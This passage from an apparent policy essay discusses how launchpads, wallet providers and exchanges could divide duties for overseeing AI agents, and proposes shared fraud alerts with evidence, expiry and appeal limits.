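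Mistakes also add up across companies. If four companies each wrongly block 1% of lawful agents, and their errors are unrelated, almost 4% of lawful agents will lose at least one service they need. Operators would also have to work out which company made the mistake and appeal to it, possibly under the law of another country.

Placing duties on launchpads alone is simpler than sharing them among several companies. A victim knows whom to sue, a regulator knows whom to inspect, and no company can assume that another is doing the checking. If duties are shared, the rules need to keep some of that clarity by making one company responsible for each safeguard. A launchpad could be responsible for the settings it gives new agents, and the wallet provider for making sure its software enforces them.

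Companies also need to share what they know, since none of them sees the whole chain. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, describes how the Beacon Network does this for stolen crypto. When investigators flag an address linked to a crime, exchanges get an immediate alert so they can respond before the money leaves. With a similar system for agents, a launchpad that pauses a fraudulent agent could send the agent's wallet address and X handle to the other companies that serve it. This would help most when the operator moved the agent to a private server but kept the same wallet or audience.

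Such alerts would need limits. Each should include supporting evidence and expire unless someone confirms it, and the operator should be able to challenge it through a single appeal that applies on every platform. Otherwise, an operator could lose a wallet, an X account and access to an exchange on the same day because of one launchpad's mistake.
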